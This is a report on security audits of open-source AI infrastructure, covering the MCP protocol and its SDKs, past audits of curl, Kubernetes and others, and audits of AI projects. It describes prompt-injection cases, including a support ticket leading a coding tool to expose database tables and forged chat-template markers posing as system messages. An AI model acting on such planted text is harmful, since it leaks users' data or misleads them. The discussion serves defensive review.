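# Security audits of open-source AI infrastructure and tool protocols

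## Tool protocols, their SDKs, and what a security audit is

A security audit is a time-limited expert review of a defined body of source code that ends in a written report of the weaknesses found. Open-source AI infrastructure is the freely published code that AI applications share, such as protocols, libraries, gateways and agent frameworks. Much of it exists because a language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To read a file, query a database or send an email, it needs ordinary software that turns its output into an action and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for that software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and many coding tools have since adopted it.

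Developers rarely implement MCP themselves. They use a software development kit (SDK), a code library that implements the protocol in one programming language. In its July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the four best-supported SDKs at close to half a billion a month and said the TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed a billion in total. By late November, Anthropic was citing more than 700 million downloads a month, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. But use has also grown, with tool calls from ChatGPT users reaching 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

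In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as one of its three founding projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux, Kubernetes and many other shared projects, formed the AAIF that month. The AAIF had 305 member organizations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and more than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). Since August 2026, the AAIF has also hosted Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025. A2A lets independent agents find one another and hand over tasks, while MCP connects an agent to tools and data (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

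### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, to separate programs called servers. Servers offer tools, which are functions the model can invoke, such as one that looks up the weather in New York. The application is called the host. It uses a separate component, called a client, to make requests to each server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients. The MCP architecture page assigns most of the security work to the host, which controls permissions, obtains the user's consent and keeps the full conversation away from the servers.

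Before any tool is called, the client sends the server a request named tools/list. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The application merges the lists from all its servers and supplies them to the model. When the user's question arrives, the model outputs a request for the tool get_weather with the location New York. This request has no effect outside the model until the application's own code finds the client connected to the right server and passes on the tool's name and arguments. In the sample code of the Model Context Protocol documentation, this handover is a one-line call to a function named call_tool.

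When that line runs, the SDK builds a message in JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for requests and replies. The message contains an identifying number, the method tools/call, the tool's name and its arguments. The SDK adds the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which the July 2026 revision requires in every request, and sends the message over the transport, the channel between client and server. On the server, another SDK, possibly written in another language, reads the bytes, parses the message, finds the named tool and calls the function that the server's developer wrote.

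That function lies outside the SDK. It may query a weather service, while a function on another server may delete a file or change a database. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". In the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the function returns a short text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The server's SDK wraps this text in a reply with the request's identifying number, the client's SDK unwraps it and matches it to the request, and the application adds it to the conversation. If both ends use an official SDK, a single call passes through SDK code four times, twice on the way out and twice on the way back.

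The returned text is now in the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, alongside the user's question. The model cannot reliably tell information from instructions there, so a sentence planted in a tool's result can change what it does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry group's guide, describes a demonstration against the database service Supabase in which text in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to expose private tables through a connected MCP server. Such an attack can work even when every message is well formed and the SDKs at both ends behave as their developers intended. The draft of the next MCP tools specification requires servers to sanitize tool outputs but only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model.

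### The two transports

Stdio, short for standard input and output, is the local transport. The client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange text through the server's input and output channels, one message per line. No network is involved, but the client has to trust the command it runs. Streamable HTTP is the network transport. The server runs independently, often on a company's own machines, and can handle many clients at once. The client sends each message as a web request to a single address.

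HTTP code has to handle requests from untrusted senders, which stdio code does not. In DNS rebinding, for example, a malicious website gets a visitor's browser to send requests to a program on the visitor's own computer. The Model Context Protocol transport rules therefore require servers to check the Origin header, in which the browser identifies the site behind a request. The tool's name appears in a header as well as in the body of the message, so that a gateway can route or authorize the request without opening the body. A server must refuse any request in which the two names differ, because an attacker could otherwise show the gateway a harmless tool and have the server run a dangerous one.

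### Specification, SDK and server

People use "MCP" loosely for three different things, and a flaw means something different in each of them.

The specification is a document with no running code, so a flaw in it is a rule that leaves people exposed even when they follow it correctly. Fixing such a flaw requires a new version. July's version, the fifth, fixed one in the login procedure. A client could confuse two authorization servers, the services that issue access rights, so it must now check which server issued a code before redeeming it.

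An SDK is a library that implements the specification. The Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* page lists ten official SDKs in three tiers of support. TypeScript, Python, C# and Go are in Tier 1, Java and Rust are in Tier 2, and Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin are in Tier 3. Each can build both clients and servers and supports both transports. Other people also publish SDKs, but the project's SDK working group has no authority over them.

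A server is a finished program that someone runs, and anyone can write one. The AAIF counted more than 10,000 published servers at its founding. Anthropic's directory is far more selective, with a little over 950 in July 2026, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). A server's own code can be flawed even when the SDK it is built on is sound. In May 2025, for example, a flaw in how the work-management company Asana separated its customers' data let information cross between organizations. The Coalition for Secure AI says this affected up to 1,000 enterprises.

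SDK flaws spread further than that. The author of a weather server does not normally write code to parse messages or inspect headers, because the SDK does this, and a package manager copies the SDK into the finished program. If a version of the SDK lacks an Origin check, so does every HTTP server built on that version, unless its developer added one by hand. Some programs depend on the SDK indirectly. The company Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, builds its open-source framework mcp-use on the official SDK, so developers who use the framework also depend on the SDK, perhaps without ever having looked at it. A fix spreads more slowly than the flaw did, because after the maintainers publish a corrected version, the owner of each program still has to install it and put out a new release.

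A bug in an SDK does not necessarily affect every server built with it. A bug in the HTTP code does no harm to a server that only uses stdio, and a program that never calls the faulty function may be safe. The ten SDKs are also separate codebases, so a parsing error in the Go version may not exist in the Python version, though a bad rule in the specification can affect all ten. It still makes sense to start with the SDKs, because nobody is going to pay experts to read 10,000 servers, and a review of a few libraries covers code that a great many of those servers run.

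### What an audit does, and what other checks do

In an audit of an SDK, reviewers, usually from outside the project, read the source code and trace how untrusted input moves through it. They also run analysis tools and try to build working attacks on the places that look weak. Each weakness they record is called a finding and normally gets a severity rating. The reviewers have limited time and examine only the code and kinds of attack they agreed to cover, which are called the scope. A report with no findings is therefore limited evidence that the SDK is secure, because it reflects only what those reviewers could find in one version of the code in the time they had.

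Several other kinds of check go by similar names.

| Check | What happens | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security audit | Experts read a stated body of source code for a set time | What weaknesses does this code have, and how could an attacker use them? |
| Penetration test | Testers attack a running system, often without seeing its source | Can someone break into this installation as it stands today? |
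| Automated scan | A program searches code, or the list of libraries it uses, for known problems | Does this software contain defects of a kind already on file? |
| Bug bounty | The owner pays outsiders who report valid flaws | What will people find if finding it earns them money? |
| Conformance test | A test suite sends prepared messages and compares the responses with the specification | Does this SDK behave as the specification prescribes? |
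| Certification | An official body measures a product, organization or person against fixed criteria | Did the candidate meet these criteria on that date? |

Audits, scans and penetration tests overlap in practice, since auditors run scanners and some penetration testers get the source code. An SDK is a library and does not run by itself, so a penetration test needs a server or client built on it and will mostly exercise the features that program uses. A bug bounty can run for years and involve far more people than an audit, but it does not guarantee coverage, because participants may all skip a dull module.

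People can mistake conformance results and certifications for evidence of a security audit. Passing every conformance test shows that an SDK does what the specification describes, but attackers look for behavior it doesn't describe. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets eight requirements for Tier 1, including a perfect conformance score, a published roadmap and comprehensive documentation, but not a security audit. The credential in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* covers a person's knowledge of MCP and doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the servers they write.

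An audit of an open-source project typically has six stages. The project and the auditors first agree on the scope, including the exact version. The version matters a good deal for MCP because the July 2026 revision dropped the opening handshake and the session identifiers, so audits of an SDK from before and after that date would examine rather different code. The auditors then review the code and send a private report to the maintainers, who may dispute a finding or its severity. The maintainers write fixes, and the auditors check them, because a patch can block one attack but leave the underlying mistake in place, or introduce another mistake. The report is published last, ideally once users can install the corrected version.

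### CVE, CVSS and advisory

A flaw in released software usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. It lets researchers, vendors and scanning tools refer to the same flaw, but it doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is. CVE-2025-5071, for example, is a flaw in AI Engine, an add-on for the website software WordPress, that let attackers gain privileges through the add-on's MCP feature. It affected more than 100,000 sites before a patch came out in June 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. Audit reports often contain findings that never get a CVE, such as a missing safeguard that attackers can't exploit on its own.

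A separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, including whether the attack can come over a network, whether the attacker needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly the attack would damage the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and those from 9.0 up as critical. Libraries are harder to score because the same SDK bug may be harmless in one program and disastrous in another, so by convention analysts assume a reasonable worst case. The basic score also doesn't reflect how many programs contain the flawed code, which is a large part of the danger for an SDK.

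A security advisory is a project's public notice of a vulnerability. It names the affected versions and the version with the fix, and usually gives the vulnerability's CVE identifier and severity score. Automated tools compare advisories with the libraries a program uses, including SDKs, and alert its developers. If maintainers fix a flaw in an SDK without publishing an advisory, developers who use the SDK have little reason to update quickly.

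The MCP project also uses the score to set deadlines for fixes. A vulnerability rated 7.0 or higher belongs to the most urgent class of bug, which maintainers must resolve within seven days for a Tier 1 SDK and two weeks for a Tier 2 SDK. The Tier 3 SDKs, which are for Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin, have no deadline.

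## Audits of other widely used open-source software

Open-source projects have commissioned such audits for more than a decade, and several have published the full reports. The audits of OpenSSL, TrueCrypt, Kubernetes and curl are among the best known.

### OpenSSL and TrueCrypt

OpenSSL is a library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. A client could send a server a very short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the claimed length against the real one, so it filled the rest of the reply with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. The project had one full-time developer at the time and received about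 $2,000 a year in donations.

Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund to which large technology companies contributed. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, which the security firm NCC Group announced in March 2015. The reviewers concentrated on the code for TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, especially how it moves between states and manages memory. They also planned to test the certificate-parsing code with fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs. The audit's scope is much better documented than its findings. OpenSSL also published a security policy with severity levels and reformatted its inconsistent source code in this period, but it did both before NCC Group's announcement, so neither change was a result of the audit.

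After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, some users suspected a deliberate backdoor in TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program whose developers were anonymous. The cryptographer Matthew Green and the security engineer Kenneth White raised more than $60,000 from the public for an independent audit. iSEC Partners, a part of NCC Group, reviewed the Windows driver and the boot loader, which starts a computer from an encrypted disk. Its report of April 2014 had 11 findings, four of medium severity and none higher. Another NCC Group team then reviewed the cryptography and in April 2015 published four findings, two of them of high severity. One of those two was that TrueCrypt, which made its keys from random numbers, carried on without a warning if Windows failed to supply randomness in the usual way.

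Neither team found evidence of a backdoor in TrueCrypt, which had been the donors' main concern. The developers had abandoned the program in May 2014, between the two reports, so any fixes had to come from successors such as VeraCrypt.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs applications across large groups of machines. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the project and paid for its first audit in 2019 as part of a wider program, rather than in response to one flaw. Kubernetes had about two million lines of code by then, according to *Captain, we've detected a disturbance in space-time* (Webster, 2019). A member of the working group that organized the audit wrote in *Kubernetes security matures* (Help Net Security) that no amount of time or money would have allowed a complete review in one go. The group therefore put much of its effort into material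 that would make the next audit faster and better.

It invited six security firms to bid and received four proposals. A joint bid from Trail of Bits and Atredis Partners won. According to Kubernetes SIG Security, the project's security group, the group's leads scored the bids on the firms' staff, their experience and the planned work, and tried not to consider cost. The leads and the two firms chose eight components to audit, including the server that receives all commands and the program that runs on each machine. CNCF's *Open sourcing the Kubernetes security audit* (2019) lists six areas that the auditors examined in each component: networking, cryptography, authentication, authorization, the handling of secrets, and the separation of users who share a system.

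The auditors also met the developers of each component and worked through a fixed list of questions, such as what an attacker could do with access to the component, what the simplest attack against it would be, and what would happen if it stopped working. The notes from one meeting record a problem found through discussion rather than with a testing tool. A single program ran both highly privileged and less privileged controllers, the parts that keep a cluster in its intended state, so an attacker who tricked one controller might be able to use the powers of another.

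The Kubernetes audit produced 37 findings, five of them high-severity. The working group published the report, a threat model, two white papers, its call for bids, and the bidders' scores with the firms' names removed. CNCF's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, said that the Kubernetes developers had addressed all the high-severity issues by the time of publication, according to Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Completes Kubernetes Cybersecurity Audit* (2019). In January 2020, CNCF announced a bug bounty for Kubernetes.

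NCC Group performed the second audit of Kubernetes, testing version 1.24 in May and June 2022. *Public Report* (Dave G., 2023) summarizes the vulnerabilities it found in several components and the problems it found in the administrator experience. The report came out on 17 April 2023, ten months after testing ended, when Kubernetes had reached version 1.27 and the tested code was three releases old. One reason for such delays is that the project's Security Response Committee reviews the findings before publication, a step that Aniszczyk and Lejano (2023) describe.

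For the third audit, Kubernetes worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source projects. Seven firms bid, and OSTIF gave the Italian firm Shielder the full 100 points on criteria that this time included cost. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* listed the audit's release for the first quarter of 2026 and described its scope as popular components outside the core. Shielder's public report is now in the security group's repository.

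Even so, according to the group's own roadmap, past audits have not covered the whole project. The roadmap still has no audit date for kubectl, the command-line tool that administrators use every day, or for ingress-nginx, which routes web traffic from outside into a cluster. In March 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a set of flaws in ingress-nginx, the worst with a severity score of 9.8. An attacker who could reach the component over the cluster's internal network could run code on it without logging in, and in a typical installation could then read every secret in the cluster. The 2019 and 2022 audits didn't focus on ingress-nginx, so they can't really be said to have missed these flaws. But a company that knew only that Kubernetes had been audited twice could not have known that ingress-nginx wasn't a focus of either audit.

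### curl

curl is a command-line tool and library for transferring data to and from web addresses. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts it at more than twenty billion installations. It is closer to an SDK than Kubernetes is, because much of its use comes through other programs that include the library.

Mozilla paid for curl's first audit in 2016 through a program for open-source security. Five reviewers from the German firm Cure53 spent 20 days on it and reported 23 issues, four of high severity and four of medium, according to Security Affairs.

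The second audit took place in the autumn of 2022. The Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, paid for it, OSTIF arranged it, and Trail of Bits did the work. According to *cURL Security Assessment* (López, Michaels and Płatek, 2022), four consultants spent five and a half engineer-weeks on it between 12 September and 7 October, and six colleagues added a combined five days. Trail of Bits' *cURL* (2022) gives a total of 9.5 weeks, presumably because it also counts a separate threat model. Stenberg, in *The 2022 curl security audit* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022), put the effort at "several hundred hours".

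The team reported 14 findings: two high, five low, five informational, and two whose severity it could not determine. Both high findings were errors in how curl manages memory. In one, curl released the same block of memory twice when it used certain older protocols through a proxy. The program may then assign that block to two tasks, and an attacker who controls what one of them writes can sometimes take over the program. An attacker could trigger the other error only by controlling the options passed to the command-line tool, which few applications allow.

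Many of the lesser findings concerned input that curl should have refused. For example, a web server can tell curl to use a different port for its next connection. Port numbers are never negative, but curl accepted -18446744073709543616 and converted it to 8000. Curl also read an address correctly when a user typed it but garbled the same kind of address when a server sent it in a redirect. López and colleagues thought this meant curl had two separate pieces of code for reading addresses, and recommended using a single one throughout.

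They also graded the code in eleven categories. It did well on organization and cryptography, and only memory safety and error handling were graded "weak". The auditors added tests to curl's fuzzing suite for code that the existing ones didn't reach, and these tests produced two of the 14 findings. One fuzzer kept running after the review ended and found another memory error, now CVE-2022-43552. Trail of Bits' *How to share what you've learned from our audits* (2022) explains that the error is missing from the report because it was found after the review. Stenberg counted it as one of two CVEs from the whole exercise, so only one of the report's 14 findings received a CVE.

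Trail of Bits delivered its draft report on 11 October and checked curl's fixes before delivering the final report in December. The curl project published the final report on 21 December. It published a third audit in February 2024, which covered only the new code for HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's main protocol, according to OSTIF's *curl audit complete*.

### Do second audits find less?

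OSTIF's *2024 Independent Security Audit Impact Report* claims that projects with follow-up audits tend to show less severe vulnerabilities and more secure development practices, as one would expect if audits make software safer. Its example is Notary, a CNCF project for signing software packages so that users can check where they came from.

ADA Logics, a firm that specializes in fuzzing, audited Notary in March and April 2023. It wrote a threat model, improved the project's fuzzing and reported seven findings that affected security. Notary's developers fixed all seven before publication that July. A second audit, ordered from Quarkslab in April 2024, had 11 findings, which OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) breaks down as one medium, one low and nine informational.

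The number of findings rose, so the claim of improvement depends on their severity. The case study gives no severities for the first seven findings, so readers can't use it to check that claim. Even if severity did fall, the two audits differ in nearly every relevant way. ADA Logics reviewed the whole project, while Quarkslab reviewed a few features added in versions 1.2 and 1.3. An audit of that amount of new code might well have produced milder findings even if Notary had never been audited before. The firms also have different specialties and may distinguish "low" from "informational" findings differently.

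Selection bias is also a problem, because projects that get a second audit have funding and maintainers who are willing to go through it again, and they would probably have improved anyway. OSTIF, whose work is arranging audits, chose the example. The pattern that experienced auditors have noticed is plausible and may be real, but there was no comparison group of similar projects without audits.

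The curl audits are also hard to compare, because Cure53 and Trail of Bits use different rating scales and the 2024 audit covered one new part of the program. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the number of important issues had fallen with every new audit, and high or medium findings did fall from eight in 2016 to two in 2022.

Counting a project's CVEs before and after an audit is a poor way to measure its effect, because the audit itself produces some and the publicity attracts other researchers. A better method would be to have two teams review the same version without seeing each other's results. If each team finds 10 flaws and 5 are the same, then each seems to catch about half of what is there, and the total is probably around 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5). This estimate is likely to be too low, since both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, but it would give some idea of how many remain.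 The repeat audits described here can't provide such an estimate, because each covered different code.

At a minimum, updated copies of curl no longer have the double-free bug that Trail of Bits found. Nobody can tell how many other flaws remain after an audit until somebody finds them.

### Flaws that auditors missed

In September 2015 James Forshaw, a researcher at Google, found two flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, which iSEC Partners had reviewed the year before. One of the flaws let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine.

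The curl case is more instructive because its records are so complete. On 11 October 2023 the project published an advisory, curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), for what Stenberg called its worst security problem in a long time. The flaw was in the code for SOCKS5, a protocol for sending traffic through a proxy. When using a SOCKS5 proxy, curl can either look up a website's address itself or send the site's name for the proxy to look up. SOCKS5 allows at most 255 bytes for the name. If the name was longer, curl set a variable indicating that it should look up the address itself.

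In *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (daniel.haxx.se, 2023), Stenberg explains the bug. The function that sets up the connection stops when it has to wait for the proxy and starts again from the top when more data arrives. Stenberg rewrote it to work this way in early 2020, and the first line of the new version reset the variable that stored the decision about how to handle an overlong name. This was harmless unless a slow proxy forced a restart, in which case curl lost the decision and copied the name into a block of memory that could be too small for it. A malicious website could trigger the overflow by redirecting curl to an address with a hostname longer than 16 kilobytes. The command-line tool was safe with its default settings because it reserved more memory, but programs that used the library were often vulnerable.

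The flaw was already in curl when Trail of Bits did its audit. Stenberg's change introduced it on 14 February 2020, and the auditors started work two years and seven months later, on a development version of curl 7.86. The flaw affects versions from 7.69 until the fix in 8.4.

The SOCKS5 code was within the agreed scope, but the auditors did not say they had read it closely. They had the entire repository to work on, and the first question on their list was whether curl safely handles input from untrusted sources, which includes a hostname that arrives in a redirect. Their list of the parts they reviewed by hand includes cookies, redirects, address parsing and a messaging protocol called MQTT, but does not mention SOCKS. López and colleagues also wrote that they had run out of time to review all of curl's protocols exhaustively, and suggested separate reviews of those that caused special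 concern.

Trail of Bits came close to finding the overflow during its audit of curl. Its finding about memory released twice also involved a proxy, and it advised curl to test more types of proxy. Stenberg later wrote that a better set of tests could have detected the overflow, though such a test would have needed a very long hostname and a slow proxy at the same time. The project regularly ran several static analyzers, which search source code for defects without running it, but none of them flagged the function. Trail of Bits ran two of its own and reported nothing there either. Jay Satiro found the flaw and reported it a year after the audit. He received $4,660, then the largest bounty for a curl bug.

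The audit's general assessment of curl was a better guide to the later SOCKS5 overflow than its list of findings. The overflow was a memory error, and memory safety and error handling had received the audit's only "weak" grade. Users who read only the two high-severity findings and saw that curl had fixed them would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the report.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The flaws described so far were mistakes, but someone deliberately put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on almost every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and released two versions containing the backdoor, 5.6.0 in February 2024 and 5.6.1 in March. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads the XZ library, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could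 have run commands there without an account.

Jia Tan had split the backdoor into parts. The harmful program was in the public repository, hidden inside what looked like damaged compressed files for testing. Compression projects normally keep such files to check that their tools can handle damaged data. The instructions that extracted the program and built it into the library came from a modified build script, which was only in the release files, the packaged archives that Linux distributions download and compile.

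An audit like the one of curl would probably have missed the XZ Utils backdoor. López and colleagues identified the code they reviewed by its commit, which specifies one version of the repository. An auditor who reviewed a commit of XZ Utils would have had the strange test files but nothing that used them, and reviewers rarely examine test data byte by byte. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the changed script, but a difference alone would not have been suspicious, because release archives made with XZ's build tools always include some generated files that the repository lacks. Someone would still have had to read the script line by line.

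To catch the attack, an audit would also have had to take place during the roughly five weeks when the compromised versions were public. Auditors depend on a project's maintainers to explain the code and fix the findings, and one of the XZ Utils maintainers, Jia Tan, was the attacker. In 2023 Jia Tan had persuaded Google to change a setting for XZ Utils in its public fuzzing service, probably so that the fuzzers would not detect preparations for the attack.

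Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. In March 2024, he noticed that remote logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to the XZ library.

Some checks do address this kind of attack. During the TrueCrypt affair, researcher Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet compiled the published source code and compared the result with the Windows program that users downloaded. The two matched apart from a few differences he could explain. This showed that iSEC and NCC Group would be reviewing the program people actually ran, though it left them to determine whether the source code was sound.

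### What carries over to a protocol with many SDKs

The 2022 curl report records exactly what the audit covered, which is the practice most worth copying for the MCP SDKs. It identifies the commit and lists what the auditors read by hand and what they had no time for. Without this record, nobody could have worked out a year later why the audit had missed the SOCKS5 flaw. A record for an SDK would also need to include the MCP specification version.

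The 2019 Kubernetes audit shows one way to divide up an audit of ten MCP SDKs. Its organizers accepted that they couldn't cover everything, asked the developers of eight components the same questions, and left documents for the next team. This would be easier with the SDKs because all ten do the same job. A collection of malformed MCP messages would also be useful for testing every SDK, whereas the fuzzing tests that Trail of Bits wrote for curl only work with curl.

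The check that release files match the source is important for SDKs. Developers install the TypeScript SDK from a public registry, as a package of JavaScript generated from the source code. An audit of the repository applies to that package only if someone also confirms that it was built from the audited commit.

Other features of these cases don't apply to the SDKs. The SDKs are all written in languages that manage memory automatically, at least by default, while curl is written in C, where the programmer has to manage it. Stenberg estimated in 2023 that 41% of all vulnerabilities found in curl would probably not have occurred in a memory-safe language. Both high-severity findings from 2022 belong to that group, but only three of the 14 findings (those two and a set of memory leaks) depend on manual memory management. Code in any language can send cookies to the wrong site after a redirect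 or interpret the same address in two different ways. Auditors of an SDK should expect fewer memory errors and spend more of their time on logic errors, which fuzzers are worse at detecting.

The amount of work also differs. Each of the four projects had one main codebase and one group of maintainers to fix it. Trail of Bits spent five and a half engineer-weeks reviewing curl's code. The same effort for each of the ten SDKs would total 55 engineer-weeks, or more than a year of work for one person. The SDKs are smaller than curl, so the real figure could be lower, but a fix in one SDK still would not fix the other nine.

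MCP also changes faster than the protocols in these cases. SOCKS5 dates from 1996, and curl has supported it since 2002. MCP has had five versions in two years. If a report on an MCP SDK took ten months to appear, as the second Kubernetes report did, the code it described might no longer be in use.

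## Which AI infrastructure has had a published audit

At least three widely used pieces of AI infrastructure have had an independent source-code audit with a public report: Safetensors in 2023, Gradio in 2024 and ExecuTorch in 2026. A search in December 2026 found no such audit of MCP, A2A or their SDKs.

### A review of 25 AI projects

Most AI projects have had much less scrutiny than those three. In late 2024, Ada Logics began the broadest review of them, covering 25 open-source projects. OSTIF supported the work, and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, paid for it.

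Korczynski and Korczynski, who wrote up the results for Ada Logics, say the firm chose projects for their popularity, GitHub activity, and relevance to building with language models. The list includes LangChain, a framework for building language model applications; the agent AutoGPT; and Ollama and llama.cpp, which run models on a user's own computer. Eight of the 25 projects come from Hugging Face, so the totals partly reflect that company's practices. None is an MCP project, because Anthropic released the protocol only as the review was starting.

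Ada Logics did not coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. It first examined how each project was run.

| Weakness | Projects out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| No static analysis for security | 19 |
| No security policy | 16 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| No tool to update dependencies automatically | 14 |
| No fuzz tests | 23 |
| No consistent review of code changes | 25 |

A security policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw privately. Without one, a researcher who finds a serious bug may have no obvious way to report it except in public. Five projects had 100 or more vulnerable dependencies, and five had nine or fewer. In a few projects, most of these dependencies were in example code, which users are less likely to run in production.

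The reviewers checked whether each code change had approval from two maintainers who had not worked on it. That standard is demanding for a small project, but many projects also merged changes that nobody had reviewed.

The firm then spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in total. It looked for traditional kinds of critical flaws and for the kinds on a top-ten list for language model applications published by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs common software weaknesses. It found 10 flaws specific to language models.

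Several of these were prompt injections. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. One application inserted an attacker's message into this text without first removing any markers from the message. The attacker could therefore end the user's message early and start a new one labeled as a system message, which carries the developer's instructions and normally has more authority. Removing the markers from untrusted text would block that attack.

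One application lets users upload documents and ask a model about them. The reviewers planted text in a single file and got the model to give harmful health advice and leave out other files. They could not trace the problem to a line of code, and they wrote that no available mechanism prevents such attacks.

In two more flaws, applications downloaded data for training or for the model's context without checking that it was the data they expected, so an attacker who took over the server could replace it. Package managers commonly use checksums or digital signatures to detect such replacements, but Korczynski and Korczynski found no such verification in any of the 25 projects.

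The reviewers also wrote fuzz tests for one project written in a language with manual memory management, and added them to OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service. The tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. These bugs are separate from the 10 language model flaws. Because OSS-Fuzz kept running the tests after the engagement, they probably helped the project more than another few hours of reading code would have.

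### Why a clean record may mean little

Thirteen of the 25 projects had published CVEs in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work in the other 12 and found none, so a user comparing libraries can't assume that one without CVEs is more secure.

A flaw gets a CVE number only after someone has found and reported it. A project with no CVEs may therefore have bad code that nobody has checked, or code that researchers checked thoroughly without finding a flaw. The search for earlier security work matters because it can help tell these cases apart.

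Twelve projects is a small group, though, and the reviewers may have missed work that left few traces. The audit of Safetensors, one of the 25, had been public since 2023, so either the project was among the 13 with CVEs or the reviewers overlooked the audit.

Their four-hour code reviews have a similar limit. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, however little of the code the reviewer has read, but finding nothing in four hours proves very little, especially in a large project, where the reviewer spends much of that time working out what the program does. The results also can't be used to rank the projects, since a reviewer may find a flaw in one and none in another because the first is easier to read. The counts of security policies and scanning tools are more dependable, because anyone can check them in a few minutes, but they describe the projects as they were in late 2024 and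 early 2025.

Researchers have since reported serious flaws in two projects on the list. CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama, disclosed in May 2026, has a severity score of 9.1. According to The Hacker News' *LLM Security*, it could let an attacker without an account read the program's entire memory, and probably affected more than 300,000 servers. In August 2026, Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported 10 vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including several kinds of memory error. Ada Logics did not necessarily miss these flaws, because some of the faulty code may be newer than its review.

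Ada Logics named the 25 projects but, to protect them, did not say which flaws it found in which. The review therefore doesn't count as a published audit of any of them. A developer who uses LangChain, for example, can't learn from the report whether LangChain had any of the 10 flaws.

### Safetensors and Gradio

Safetensors is a file format for a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Many developers had stored weights with pickle, a Python format whose files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, which makes models from strangers risky to open. Hugging Face created Safetensors to hold only data. In 2023, Hugging Face and two other AI organizations, EleutherAI and Stability AI, commissioned an audit of the format from Trail of Bits. The auditors found no flaw that let a file run code, but they found imprecise wording in the format's specification and missing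 checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once. Hugging Face corrected both and then moved toward making Safetensors its default.

Gradio is a Python library for putting a web interface on a model. Hugging Face hired Trail of Bits to audit version 5, and the two published the results jointly in October 2024, with Trail of Bits linking to the full report. One finding was that Gradio accepted "null" as a value of the Origin header. A malicious page can make the browser send that value, so it could make requests to a copy of Gradio on the visitor's own machine. MCP servers that use HTTP also have to check the Origin header.

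### The ExecuTorch audit

ExecuTorch is part of PyTorch, a widely used family of machine learning software, and runs models on phones and other small devices. A developer exports a model to a PTE file, which the ExecuTorch runtime loads and runs on the device. Alpha-Omega funded an audit of ExecuTorch, and OSTIF arranged it. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) mainly examined whether a malicious file could corrupt the memory of the program that loads it.

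The three Trail of Bits consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on the audit between 12 January and 11 February 2026. At 40 hours a week, that is 360 hours, 90 times as long as Ada Logics spent reading each of its projects. They concentrated on the C++ runtime and examined four of the backends, the parts that pass calculations to particular hardware or specialized libraries. They did not review six other backends in depth, including those for Apple's CoreML and Qualcomm chips. They also left out the code that connects ExecuTorch to Android and iOS, a considerable gap because the software is meant for phones.

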